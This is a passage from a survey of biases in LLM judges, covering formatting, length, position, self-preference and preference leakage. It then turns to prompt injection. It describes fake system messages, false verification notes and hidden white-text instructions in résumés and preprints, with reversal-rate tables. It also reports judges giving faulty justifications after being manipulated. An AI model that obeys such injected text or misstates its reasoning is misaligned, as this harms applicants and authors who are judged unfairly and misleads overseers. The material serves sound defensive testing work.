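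Comparing these percentages directly can also mislead. If, for each pair, 57% of readers slightly preferred the markdown version, a judge that correctly predicted the majority's choice would pick markdown 100% of the time. The judges' near-unanimous choices still look like a fault, because the judges could have declared a tie, which would have been a better answer for two versions of the same content. But the 40-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two people doesn't measure how large that fault is.

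The preference also varied by subject. Soumik scored it as the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored 1.00 on mathematics, meaning they chose markdown every time. On creative writing, they scored 0.25 and 0. Headings and lists may help readers follow a proof, but they would be odd in a short story. A team that checks its judge only on stories could therefore miss a strong preference on technical answers.

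JudgeBiasBench supports the finding with a different design, which adds attractive formatting to the worse answer and removes it from the better one. This reversed 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, more than any of the other eleven biases in the benchmark. It reversed 14% of o4-mini's.

The 22% may even be too low, because an LLM judge was used to filter the test pairs. To check that the edits had not changed which answer was better, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the edited pairs and kept only those on which it still agreed with the original human label. This left 304 of the 500 pairs prepared for the formatting test. Some of the discarded pairs no doubt had faulty edits. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also favored markdown more than any other judge in Soumik's test, so the filter probably removed some valid pairs on which the formatting had swayed it, the very cases the test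 was meant to detect.

### Why studies disagree about length

Depending on which study one reads, judges reward long answers, ignore length or dislike padding. The studies made different edits:

| Study | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subramanian | Pads the worse answer | 3% of verdicts change for GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Pads the better answer | All five generative judges from 2026 are biased against padding |
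| Soumik | Expands a 64-word answer to about 178 words with little new content | Llama, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash prefer the long version, GPT-4o is neutral, Claude slightly prefers the short one |
| Zhou and colleagues | Lengthens the worse answer and shortens the better one | Reverses 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, 31% of o4-mini's and 66% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's |

The first two results are compatible. If current judges mark padding down, padding the worse answer only reinforces verdicts that were already correct, so the flip rate stays close to zero. Subramanian's 3% is therefore evidence that these judges don't reward padding, but not that they ignore it. Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo did reward it, so part of the disagreement arises because judges have changed since the older studies.

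The instructions also differed. Subramanian told the judges not to let length influence them, as did Lukassen and colleagues, while Soumik's baseline prompt asked only for a verdict and reasons. Soumik's result for Claude is also small, since a score of −0.12 on 50 pairs means a net six verdicts for the shorter answer.

The effect of length also depends on what the extra text contains. Padding repeats the obvious, but added detail can make an answer look more thorough. Subramanian tested this with RM-Bench, which has plainer and more elaborate versions of correct and incorrect answers. GPT-5.6 without reasoning picked the correct answer 92% of the time when the correct answer was more elaborate and 84% when the incorrect answer was. Haiku 5.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 71%. A current judge may therefore discount padding but still give too much credit to a detailed wrong answer.

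A test of length should also include cases where the longer answer is better, because otherwise a judge that always chose the shorter answer might seem unaffected by padding. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length and asked the five judges to compare them with the originals. Each judge preferred the original at least 88% of the time.

### Why studies disagree about position

The order of the answers now barely affects the strongest judges. In Subramanian's test, GPT-5.6 with reasoning changed 1% of its JudgeBench verdicts when the answers swapped places. Lukassen and colleagues found an excess of at most 6 points for generative judges from 2026, compared with 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both older models.

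Soumik goes further and calls position bias negligible even for GPT-4o and other models of its generation. The difference comes from the test, in which Soumik showed the judges two identical answers and counted how much more often they chose the first than the second. A judge that detects that the answers are identical can call a tie and score zero for position bias, but in most real comparisons the answers differ.

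In Soumik's own MT-Bench results, which use real pairs, order affected roughly one in six of GPT-4o's verdicts, even though the same model had shown almost no position bias on identical answers. GPT-4o called 4% of the pairs ties when it judged each pair once, and 21% when it judged each pair in both orders, with any contradiction counting as a tie.

The effect of answer order also depends on how difficult the pairs are. On JudgeBench's hard questions, a judge that can't tell which answer is correct has little to go on except their order. Haiku 5.5 changed 29% of its verdicts on these questions when the answers were swapped. Anyone using a small or cheap judge should run the swap test on their own pairs, whatever the results for larger models.

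### When changed verdicts cancel out

Zhou and colleagues tested eleven generative judges and seven reward models on JudgeBiasBench, which covers twelve kinds of bias, from length and formatting to gender and race. Their main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after an edit meant to trigger a bias. Averaged over the biases, this share was 10% to 12% for strong general-purpose models, 35% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 24% to 42% for smaller models trained specially as judges.

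The measure leaves out verdicts that change from wrong to right, and for the better judges there were many of these:

| Judge | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Net loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1,087 | 118 | 22 points |
| o4-mini | 476 | 273 | 5 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 384 | 291 | 2 points |

The edits were meant to make the worse answer more appealing, yet 40% of the verdicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had originally got wrong became right. Some of these changes are presumably noise on close pairs, and others may come from the judge penalizing a feature it was expected to favor. The benchmark didn't rerun judges on the unedited pairs, so its results can't separate the two causes. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, nine verdicts moved toward the worse answer for every one that moved away, which is much better evidence that the edits swayed the judge.

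The net loss matters more for a leaderboard, and the total number of changes matters more when individual verdicts have consequences, as in screening job applications.

### Searching for biases nobody has listed

These tests all start with a feature that someone already suspects, whereas *BiasScope* automatically searches for new ones. Its teacher model rewrites the worse answers to display seven known biases, and the judge then compares the pairs and explains its verdicts. When the judge chooses the wrong answer, it has to explain its reasoning further, and the teacher searches these explanations for new biases.

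The teacher next rewrites the worse answers in JudgeBench to show each candidate bias. If the judge makes more errors than before, the candidate joins the list and the cycle starts again. The biases found this way included a preference for new or unusual information and one for answers that repeat the source's exact wording.

The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models, and the rewrites raised their error rates by 6.9 points on average. The counts may be too high, because a candidate passes if it raises the error rate by any amount, with no test of significance. Rewriting hundreds of answers will raise the error rate slightly about half the time even if the bias has no effect. The search is better used as a source of ideas for controlled tests.

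*BiasScope* also tried to show that its rewrites did not work merely by making answers longer. On another benchmark, the rewrites raised the error rates of a Llama and a Mistral model by 21 points on average. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to their original length, the rise was only 2 points. They take this 2-point rise as proof that length isn't the main cause. The more natural reading is that most of the effect depended on the extra length, although the cuts may also have removed the sentences that carried the bias.

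The same method produced JudgeBench-Pro, a set of 1,178 deliberately difficult pairs. GPT-4o got 74.7% of them wrong, and four of the five models tested did about as badly as guessing or worse. These error rates don't estimate how often judges fail in ordinary use, because the researchers generated 6,200 rewritten pairs and kept only those that Qwen3-32B had misjudged in both orders. They then removed any pairs whose two answers turned out to be equivalent. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 did best, with an error rate of 20.4%, which shows that pairs that fool one judge don't always fool another.

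### Why surface features sway judges

The training data is one likely cause. A model trained on people's choices, which tend to favour longer and better-formatted answers, can learn to reward length and formatting as well as quality. The reward model results in JudgeBiasBench are consistent with this. Two of the models, both built on Llama 3.1 8B, were equally accurate on unedited pairs (83%), but the edits reversed 11% of one model's correct verdicts and 23% of the other's. Zhou and colleagues attribute the first model's greater resistance to its larger and cleaner set of training preferences.

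*BiasScope* offers more direct evidence, because its researchers changed the data themselves. When they trained a Mistral model on a popular preference dataset, its error rate as a judge rose from 14.3% to 20.6%. When they rewrote the dataset's rejected answers before training to display the biases they had found, so that surface appeal no longer went with the preferred answer, the error rate fell from 14.3% to 13.3%. A Llama model showed the same pattern, with smaller changes.

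Another possible cause is that many judges give a verdict without reasoning first. Subramanian tested GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning. Reasoning cut the effect of order from 10% of verdicts to 1%, but it barely changed the effect of citations or an angry tone, and did not change the effect of added length. This makes sense if order matters mainly when a judge hasn't worked out which answer is right, whereas a judge that considers angry answers worse can reach the same verdict after reasoning.

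Soumik's results are similarly mixed. Asking the judges to analyse both answers step by step reduced Claude Sonnet 4's markdown score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. But it also gave GPT-4o, which had been nearly neutral on length, a clear preference for longer answers, with a score of 0.26.

Decision models, which never write out any reasoning, are more susceptible to some cues than the models they are built on. A false claim that most people preferred one answer changed 6% of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26% and 27% for Perplexity Decider and Clef, two decision models built on it. Lukassen and colleagues can't say whether the lack of written reasoning is responsible, because the decision models also had extra training and received requests in a different format.

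In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside the model. They took answers to questions from nine benchmarks and added cues such as a citation, padding or a note about earlier reviewers' opinions. Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. Cues that reflected badly on an answer lowered its score more than flattering cues raised it, which matches the pattern for tone and citations above.

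For three small open models, Xu and colleagues also recorded the activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model reads. When a cue changed the score, it tended to shift the activations in a consistent direction, which differed for each type of cue. They then shifted the activations in that direction while the model read a clean answer, which biased the score. Shifting them the opposite way while the model read an edited answer brought the score back towards normal. Random shifts of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

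The activations could also help predict when a cue would lower a score. On three benchmarks not used to find the directions, a simple formula based on them ranked a lowered score above an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a prediction from the text alone and 50% for guessing.

This is good evidence that the bias is systematic inside these models and not just noise in their outputs, but it has limits as an explanation. Xu and colleagues derived the directions from cases in which a cue had clearly changed the score, and they note that many edits changed nothing. They claim only that pushing the activations along these directions is enough to produce a biased score, not that the model normally arrives at one this way. The activations also don't show why training created these directions. Because the method requires access to a model's internals, someone using a commercial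 judge through its public interface has to rely on controlled edits.

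## Testing whether the judge favours its own or related models

A test for self-preference compares how the judge treats its own answers with how it treats equally good or bad answers from other models. Controlled edits can show whether a judge reacts to lists or an angry tone, but they can't test for self-preference because no edit can change which model wrote an answer.

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own answer higher than human labels or known correctness justify. Choosing its own answer because it is the only correct one doesn't count. The definition applies whatever the cause, because a judge that overlooks its own errors distorts a ranking as much as one that recognises its own style.

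### Why a raw win rate is not enough

Suppose three judges each compare 100 of their own answers with another model's, and an answer key shows which answer in each pair is better. The last row shows the same comparison after the judge's answers that the key marks as worse are replaced with equally bad ones from a third model.

| | Judge P | Judge Q | Judge R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks its own answer | 70 | 70 | 70 |
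| Own answer is better | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Picks its own answer when it is worse | 5 of 30 (17%) | 22 of 50 (44%) | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| Picks the third model's bad answer | 17% | 10% | 44% |

Judges P, Q and R each pick their own answers 70% of the time. P's answers deserve that win rate. Q accepts bad answers mainly when they are its own, which is self-preference. R accepts bad answers from any model, so it is a poor judge but doesn't favour itself. The early figures from Zheng and colleagues compared the judge's choices with human votes, and that comparison doesn't separate Q from R.

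### How much of the preference is deserved

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 open models from 2024 on maths, factual questions and code, using pairs in which only one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time. On factual questions and code, the figures for the largest Qwen and Llama models were 81% to 89%.

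However, when its own answer was the wrong one, Qwen2.5-72B still chose it in 86% of maths pairs and 73% of factual ones. Both results can hold because a strong model is rarely wrong. For example, if a model's answer is correct in 90 of 100 pairs, and it chooses its own answer in 89 of those and in 9 of the 10 where it is wrong, then 91% of the times it chooses its own answer, that answer is correct, even though it misses nearly all its own mistakes.

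Even the 86% figure doesn't prove self-preference, because a model that got a problem wrong may accept anyone's wrong answer, as judge R does. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran four earlier studies with the control in the table's last row. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

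That average understates the problem for some large models. It includes many tests in which the judge chose its own bad answers less often than other models' bad answers, and these count as more than 100% explained, so they offset the others. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 54% probability of being better, and 20 of those 54 points remained after the control. On factual questions 19 of 62 points remained, and on code 10 of 26. For Llama 3.3 70B, 23 of 65 points remained on factual questions but none on maths. Each result rests on 20 to 58 wrong answers, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

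The developer's reply is therefore right about most of the raw preference, but some of the strongest models in the study favoured themselves more than their skill or confusion can explain.

### Twenty models and answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove differences in quality before testing for bias. Twenty models answered 100 everyday prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers to the same prompt as equal in quality if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

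Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones in both orders. Only a choice of its own answer both times counted. As a baseline, the researchers had it compare pairs written by other models and counted how often it chose a designated answer both times. The bias is the difference between the two rates:

| Judge | Chose own answer | Baseline | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
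| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine marked them down, and three showed no significant bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reported that the study showed smarter models are not fairer judges, but left out the nine that marked down their own answers.

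The study shows that a capable judge can be heavily biased. Thirteen models passed a basic test by choosing the clearly better of two answers at least 80% of the time. Six of them favoured themselves by more than 8 points, and four marked themselves down by more than 8. The quality of a model's own answers did not predict its bias. The study is weaker evidence on whether bias grows or shrinks as models improve, because the thirteen scored between 81% and 87% on 100 pairs each, which is too close to rank them by skill.

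The baseline also corrects for less than Yang and colleagues say. They argue that it removes general preferences, such as one for long answers. But the baseline covers each pair from both sides, so a preference for length raises the rate for one answer, lowers it for the other, and cancels out. It doesn't cancel out when the judge's own answers are the long ones, so some of LongCat's 31 points could come from a style that LongCat would favour in any model's answers. Having other judges compare the same pairs would help to show how much.

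### Self-preference when marking against a rubric

A rubric might be expected to prevent self-preference, since the judge only has to say whether a response meets each criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models on criteria that a program can check, so that the correct verdict was known. They calculated:

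ratio = share of its own failed criteria that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it passes

For code, each criterion was one test that the program had to pass. As a judge, GPT-5 wrongly marked as passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs had failed (38%), but only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs had failed. The first rate is 20 times the second, and a ratio of 1 would mean no self-preference. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 30% and 17%. Eight of the 12 judges had ratios reliably above 1.

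GPT-5's failures may be harder to spot than a weaker model's, so Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only the tests that both had failed. The ratio was still 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3-235B, though with wide margins of error. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the original figure.

On simple instructions such as "no commas", only two judges had a ratio reliably above 1. GPT-5 broke 32 of these instructions and wrongly judged that it had followed 7 of them, so its error rate of 22% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Testing a strong judge requires enough questions to collect a useful number of its own failed responses.

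The medical conversations had no answer key, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five models. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and the small Gemma 3 4B by 10.9, while Llama 4 Maverick showed no significant bias. These figures measure each judge against other judges, and doctors might disagree with all of them.

Having the judge reason first does not reliably reduce self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges choose their own wrong answers less often, but when Roytburg and colleagues added their control, the benefit was inconsistent and some Qwen models got worse. Reasoning can help a judge reject wrong answers from any source, so it may choose its own wrong answers less often and still favour them over others'. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the simple instructions rose from 84%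 to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

### Recognition, familiarity and shared errors

The oldest of the three main explanations is that judges recognise their own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare news summaries. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at this, self-preference rose and fell with recognition. They noted that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference.

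Later evidence is mixed. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with their control and found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' worse summaries. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open judges which answers were their own. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for answers the judges correctly identified as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. This fits the recognition explanation, but judges could produce the same pattern by labelling any answer they rate highly as their own.

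In 2024, Wataoka and colleagues proposed familiarity as a simpler explanation. A language model predicts text, and its own writing is easy for it to predict. As Tech Times describes it, predictable text reads as fluent and correct, so it gets a higher mark whether or not the judge knows who wrote it. If familiarity were the only cause, self-preference would disappear among answers that the judge finds equally predictable. Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by predictability. In the most predictable quarter, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 on code, 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on simple instructions. Familiarity could account for the last two but probably not for code. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers to conclude much.

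The remaining explanation is that a judge repeats its own errors. A model that misreads a problem while writing a program may misread it again while marking. Models from different developers also share some errors. When five judges from different families marked criteria that every model had failed, they agreed on which to pass more than they would have by chance. Shared errors make judges less accurate, but they lead to self-preference only when they are mostly limited to the judge and related models. Repeated errors can't be the full explanation either, because Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they restricted the control to models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge.

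### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour models trained on data that the judge or a related model produced. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this bias its name. Developers often train new models on text written by stronger ones, so the conditions for this bias are common.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained copies of two smaller models, the students, on each set of answers, then had the three larger models, the teachers, judge the students against each other. The leakage score is the percentage by which a teacher's win rate for its own student exceeds the average win rate that student gets from the two teachers. If each teacher gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other teacher gives that student 38%, the average is 50% and the score is 24%.

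GPT-4o and Gemini had scores of 24% and 28% with the two student models. GPT-4o and Llama had scores close to zero, so leakage doesn't affect every pair. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it weakened as the relation between the judge and the source of the training data became more distant:

| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
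| A model from the same family and series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but a different series | 2.8% |

The score rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no safe threshold. It fell to 5.2% when the teachers supplied only preferences between answers instead of answers to imitate.

These scores show that the teachers favour their own students more than other teachers do, but not which teacher is right. A separate check against human labels suggests that the students get undeserved credit. GPT-4 wrongly chose an answer from one of its students 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected one.

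Recognition doesn't seem to cause the bias, since the teachers identified their students' answers no better than by guessing. Style is a more likely cause. A small classifier could tell the three teachers' students apart 82% of the time, and rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that giving answers a uniform style reduces judges' preference for their own answers.

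### What this does to a leaderboard

Suppose three models should score 71, 70 and 68, and the third is also the judge. If it overrates itself by 4.6 points, as GPT-5 did on the medical conversations, it moves from last place to first with 72.6. Bias matters most near the top of a leaderboard, where gaps are often this small.

Judges can also favour related models. On code, GPT-5 wrongly passed the failed tests of GPT-oss-120B, a related model, about 12 times as often as those of unrelated models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of the same bias in judges that handle both images and text. In nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models, the judge favoured the related model.

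Evidence from public leaderboards is weaker. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, which used a GPT-4 model as its judge, with Chatbot Arena's human votes. The judge ranked itself one place higher than people did, and ranked three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT outputs, an average of 1.33 places higher. Favouritism would produce differences in this direction, but these are too small and cover too few models to rule out chance or a difference in the prompts.

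A judge can still favour related models, or models trained on its output, after its own model is removed from the leaderboard. These models are hard to identify because developers seldom disclose whose text they trained on. A more practical check is to have a judge from an unrelated family score the same responses and see which models change rank. If the models related to the first judge all drop, human raters should review those responses before anyone publishes the ranking.

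## Testing whether a response can give the judge instructions

An injected instruction is text in a response that addresses the judge and directs it to give a particular verdict. It is usually deliberate, whereas length, formatting and self-preference can distort a verdict without anyone trying to influence the judge. A judge can pass every test described so far and still follow an injected instruction, so this weakness needs its own test.

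### Why a judge may obey the text it is judging

An LLM judge reads its own instructions, the question and the response as one stream of text. The prompt usually labels each part, but the labels are in the same stream, and nothing guarantees that the judge won't follow instructions written in the response. Developers train models to give some sources more authority than others, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

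A model can't tell from an instruction's wording whether it is legitimate, so it has to work out who is asking. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) discusses requests to shortlist a job applicant who lacks a required qualification. Such a request is a valid decision if it comes from an administrator with the right to make exceptions, but an attack if it comes from the applicant. When the researchers gave four recent models a hiring rule without saying who could change it, the models obeyed 65% of such requests from staff who had no right to make them.

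Roy and colleagues also hid three kinds of text in résumés. The first was a direct command to return a particular verdict. The second was a false claim of authority, which made the text appear to come from someone the judge should trust, such as a manager who had approved an exception. The third left the verdict to the judge but was meant to lower the standard of evidence, for example by asking the judge to accept related experience in place of a required qualification. The third is probably the hardest to police, because honest applicants also argue that their related experience should count.

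On other tasks, a false claim of authority can imitate a system message, the part of a prompt where developers set a model's rules. It can also be a note that someone has already verified the answer. Many injected texts follow a false claim of verification with a request for the higher score.

### How to run a fair test

The tester uses only pairs on which the judge already picks the better response, because the test measures how often added instructions reverse a correct verdict. The tester adds the instructions to the worse response, has the judge compare each pair again in both orders, and counts how many verdicts become wrong.

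These tests are still worth running, because overall accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose a judge is right on 240 of 300 pairs. Adding the text makes 24 of those 240 verdicts wrong, a reversal rate of 10%. But in other pairs the judge marks down the response containing the text, which corrects 36 of its 60 wrong verdicts. Overall accuracy therefore rises from 80% to 84% despite the reversals.

This test needs the same controls as the tests for surface features: judging the unedited pairs twice, trying a neutral addition, and editing each response in turn. Adding the injected text to the better response is especially important, because a judge that marks down every response containing such text will look perfect if only the worse responses contain it.

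This test also needs a set of honest responses that merely mention grading. A teacher may have asked for a marking scheme, a security paper may quote an injected instruction, and a student may truthfully say they checked the answer. If a warning in the judge's prompt cuts reversals from 10% to 1% but lowers accuracy on these honest responses from 85% to 75%, the report should include both changes.

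The test has to run on the whole system, including the software that extracts text from files. White text on a white page can affect the judge only if that software passes it on. Position may matter too, so Roy and colleagues placed their text at the top, middle and end of résumés.

### The judges of 2024 and 2025

Early judges were easy to manipulate. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) found that a plain command succeeded in 32% of attempts against GPT-4, 30% against Claude 3 Opus, and 58% to 67% against three small or mid-sized open models. Al Masoud and colleagues cite success rates of 89% to 99% for text that researchers optimised against the judge.

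Maloyan and Namiot's figures are rough. They counted any changed verdict, or any score that moved by at least two points, as a success, even if the change did not favour the manipulated response. Some of their successes may therefore be ordinary variation in the judge's verdicts and scores. Several of the percentages also cannot be shares of the 200 trials reported for each result, since 32.4% of 200 would be 64.8 trials.

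A more capable model was sometimes easier to fool. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) tested judges that rate how well a passage answers a search query. GPT-4o resisted passages stuffed with the query's words, but it was often easier to mislead with inserted sentences than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

Al Masoud and colleagues report that one short phrase could inflate pointwise scores much more reliably than it could win comparisons. The survey also separates writers who can alter only their own response from attackers who can alter the judge's prompt. The attackers succeeded about 15 percentage points more often, but an organisation can stop outsiders from altering its prompt, while it has to accept their responses.

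### What changed by November 2026

The best recent evidence is the test by Subramanian from which the first section took two results. It used 150 pairs each from JudgeBench and the instruction-following benchmark LLMBar, and tried three texts on the worse response, one at a time. The first was the note to the evaluator, which said that someone had verified the response and that it deserved the better rating. The second imitated a system message demanding top marks. The third had the response vouch for its own correctness, without asking the judge for anything. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts that each text reversed in pairwise judging:

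| Judge | Verification note | Fake system message | Claim of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3 | 42.8 | not tested |
| DReX-Max (decision model) | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 23.3 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
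| Kev-4B (decision model) | 32.2 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| Mercury-Decide (decision model) | 49.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

The note reversed between 0.4% and 2.3% of the correct verdicts from the four frontier configurations, and 77.3% of those from Qwen3.5-4B, a generative judge with 4 billion parameters. For the 14 decision models, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 49%. DReX-Max had no reversals, but it had only roughly 258 correct verdicts that could be reversed, so its true rate could still be about 1%.

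For most of the vulnerable judges, the note changed far more verdicts than the fake system message did. Developers may have trained their models to distrust obvious imitations of system messages, whereas a claim of prior verification looks like relevant evidence. A team that tests only crude commands would consider Mercury-Decide safe, because the fake system message changed only 1.2% of its verdicts, but the note changed almost half.

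Model size doesn't explain the differences between decision models. The note reversed 23% of correct pairwise verdicts for the smallest Kev model, with 0.8 billion parameters, 32% for the 4-billion version and 36% for the 9-billion one. Qwen3.5-4B and Kev-4B share a base model, but the note reversed more than twice as many of Qwen's verdicts.

Asking a series of yes/no questions about each response separately often helped. It cut the note's effect on Jev from 23.3% to 4.9% and on Mercury-Decide from 49.0% to 19.8%. These reductions partly conflict with the older finding that pointwise judging is more vulnerable, perhaps because a general claim of quality has less influence on answers to specific questions. But the same change raised DReX-Max's reversals under the fake system message from 5.1% to 21.7%, so a team that changes how it asks its judge for verdicts needs to repeat the test.

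Some judges became more accurate with the note present. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, as it lost about five correct verdicts but corrected about 45 of its 76 wrong ones. Subramanian suggests that the judges treated the note as evidence against the response. That is reasonable when only wrong responses carry notes, as in this test, but the results don't show how often Haiku would reject a correct response because of a note.

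Better models can't be credited with all of the improvement since 2025, because Subramanian told every judge to ignore instructions and claims about grading inside the responses. Without such a warning, three of the four recent models in Roy and colleagues' study often followed instructions hidden in résumés.

The three texts were also fixed and identical for every judge. A low reversal rate shows that a judge resists those texts and perhaps similar ones, but not that it would resist an attacker who can see its verdicts and keep rewriting. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, adapting the text to the model raised the success rate against GPT-4 from 32% to 46%. The next section covers adaptive attacks.

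### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in scientific publishing, describes a July 2025 audit that found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 18 preprints on arXiv, a public archive of scientific papers. The instructions were often in white or microscopic type and asked for a favourable assessment or for particular content in the review. The count includes only the preprints that the audit found, so it doesn't measure how common the practice was.

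Researchers who hid instructions in their papers had some reason to expect an AI reader. According to one estimate in the survey, AI helped to write at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. Controlled studies found that hidden instructions led AI reviewers to give higher ratings and mention fewer weaknesses, though some models were much more resistant than others. There is little evidence so far that hidden instructions have changed an official decision on whether to accept a paper.

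Conferences have responded with rules for both authors and reviewers. AISTATS 2026 lets authors use AI if they take responsibility for the result, but it treats hidden requests for a favourable review as misconduct. It also bars reviewers from using language models. ICML 2026 used the same technique to detect AI-written reviews, by placing randomised hidden marks in manuscripts. Such marks cause a language model to include a rare phrase or citation in any review it writes. People checked each flagged review by hand before the conference penalised reviewers who had agreed not to use AI.

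In an earlier test of this method, hidden requests for a random citation worked in 98.6% of AI reviews on average. A model may well follow a hidden request for a harmless citation but refuse one for a high score, so a judge's resistance to requests for a better verdict is weak evidence that it ignores hidden text in general.

*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports that superficially rewriting a paper's abstract led to better AI reviews, without any hidden command. This kind of manipulation belongs with the optimised answers in the next section.

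### Ranking job applicants

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten applicants for an IT support job. They added one sentence to a résumé, either praise for the candidate or an instruction to rank the candidate above all others.

When all ten applicants were equally qualified and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked them, either sentence moved a candidate up by about four places. The average starting place was 5.5, so the candidate typically finished first or second. GPT-4o-mini, the older model, was less affected by praise. Praise improved the candidate's place in 7% of rounds, compared with 60% for the command.

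In another test by Baxi and colleagues, five applicants had ten years of experience and five had only five years. With DeepSeek, the command moved a weaker candidate up by 6.5 places on average. Even if the five weaker candidates had always started in the bottom five places, their average starting place would have been eighth, so a gain of 6.5 places would put a candidate first or second, ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience. This looks worse than the paper's conclusion that differences in quality limit manipulation on average and that weaker candidates can "occasionally" overtake stronger ones.

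The advantage shrank as more applicants used the same trick and almost vanished once about eight in ten did. The judge may still have been just as easy to fool, because applicants can rise in a ranking only by moving above others. If eight of ten equally qualified applicants inject a command and the judge puts all eight at the top, they gain an average of one place, while the two honest applicants finish last. A judge that scores each résumé separately could raise every manipulated score.

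Roy and colleagues tested newer models on résumés for 14 jobs. They reported that the models followed hidden instructions about 96% of the time without protection and less than 6% of the time with it, though the lower figure does not hold for every model. With GPT-OSS-120B, a warning that the résumé was not a source of instructions stopped every observed attack. Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed the hidden instructions when the researchers added both the warning and a marker between all the words of the résumé. The section on making judges harder to fool covers such markers and other defences.

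They also checked the models' justifications in 2,191 cases where the original decision was not the one the attacker wanted. The attack reversed 93 of these decisions, and each time the new justification had a problem, such as marking a missing qualification as present. A recruiter who reads only the model's explanation might therefore see nothing wrong. In another eight cases, the decision stayed the same but its justification became faulty. Counting only reversed decisions misses those cases, so if people rely on a judge's written assessments, the assessments need checking too.

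### Injections in other languages

A test in English may say little about text in other languages. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, inserted instructions in eight languages into passages from a standard set of search results. Two open models then judged how relevant each passage was to its query. The table gives the false-positive rates, meaning how often the model overrated a passage compared with human judges:

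| Language of the instruction | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
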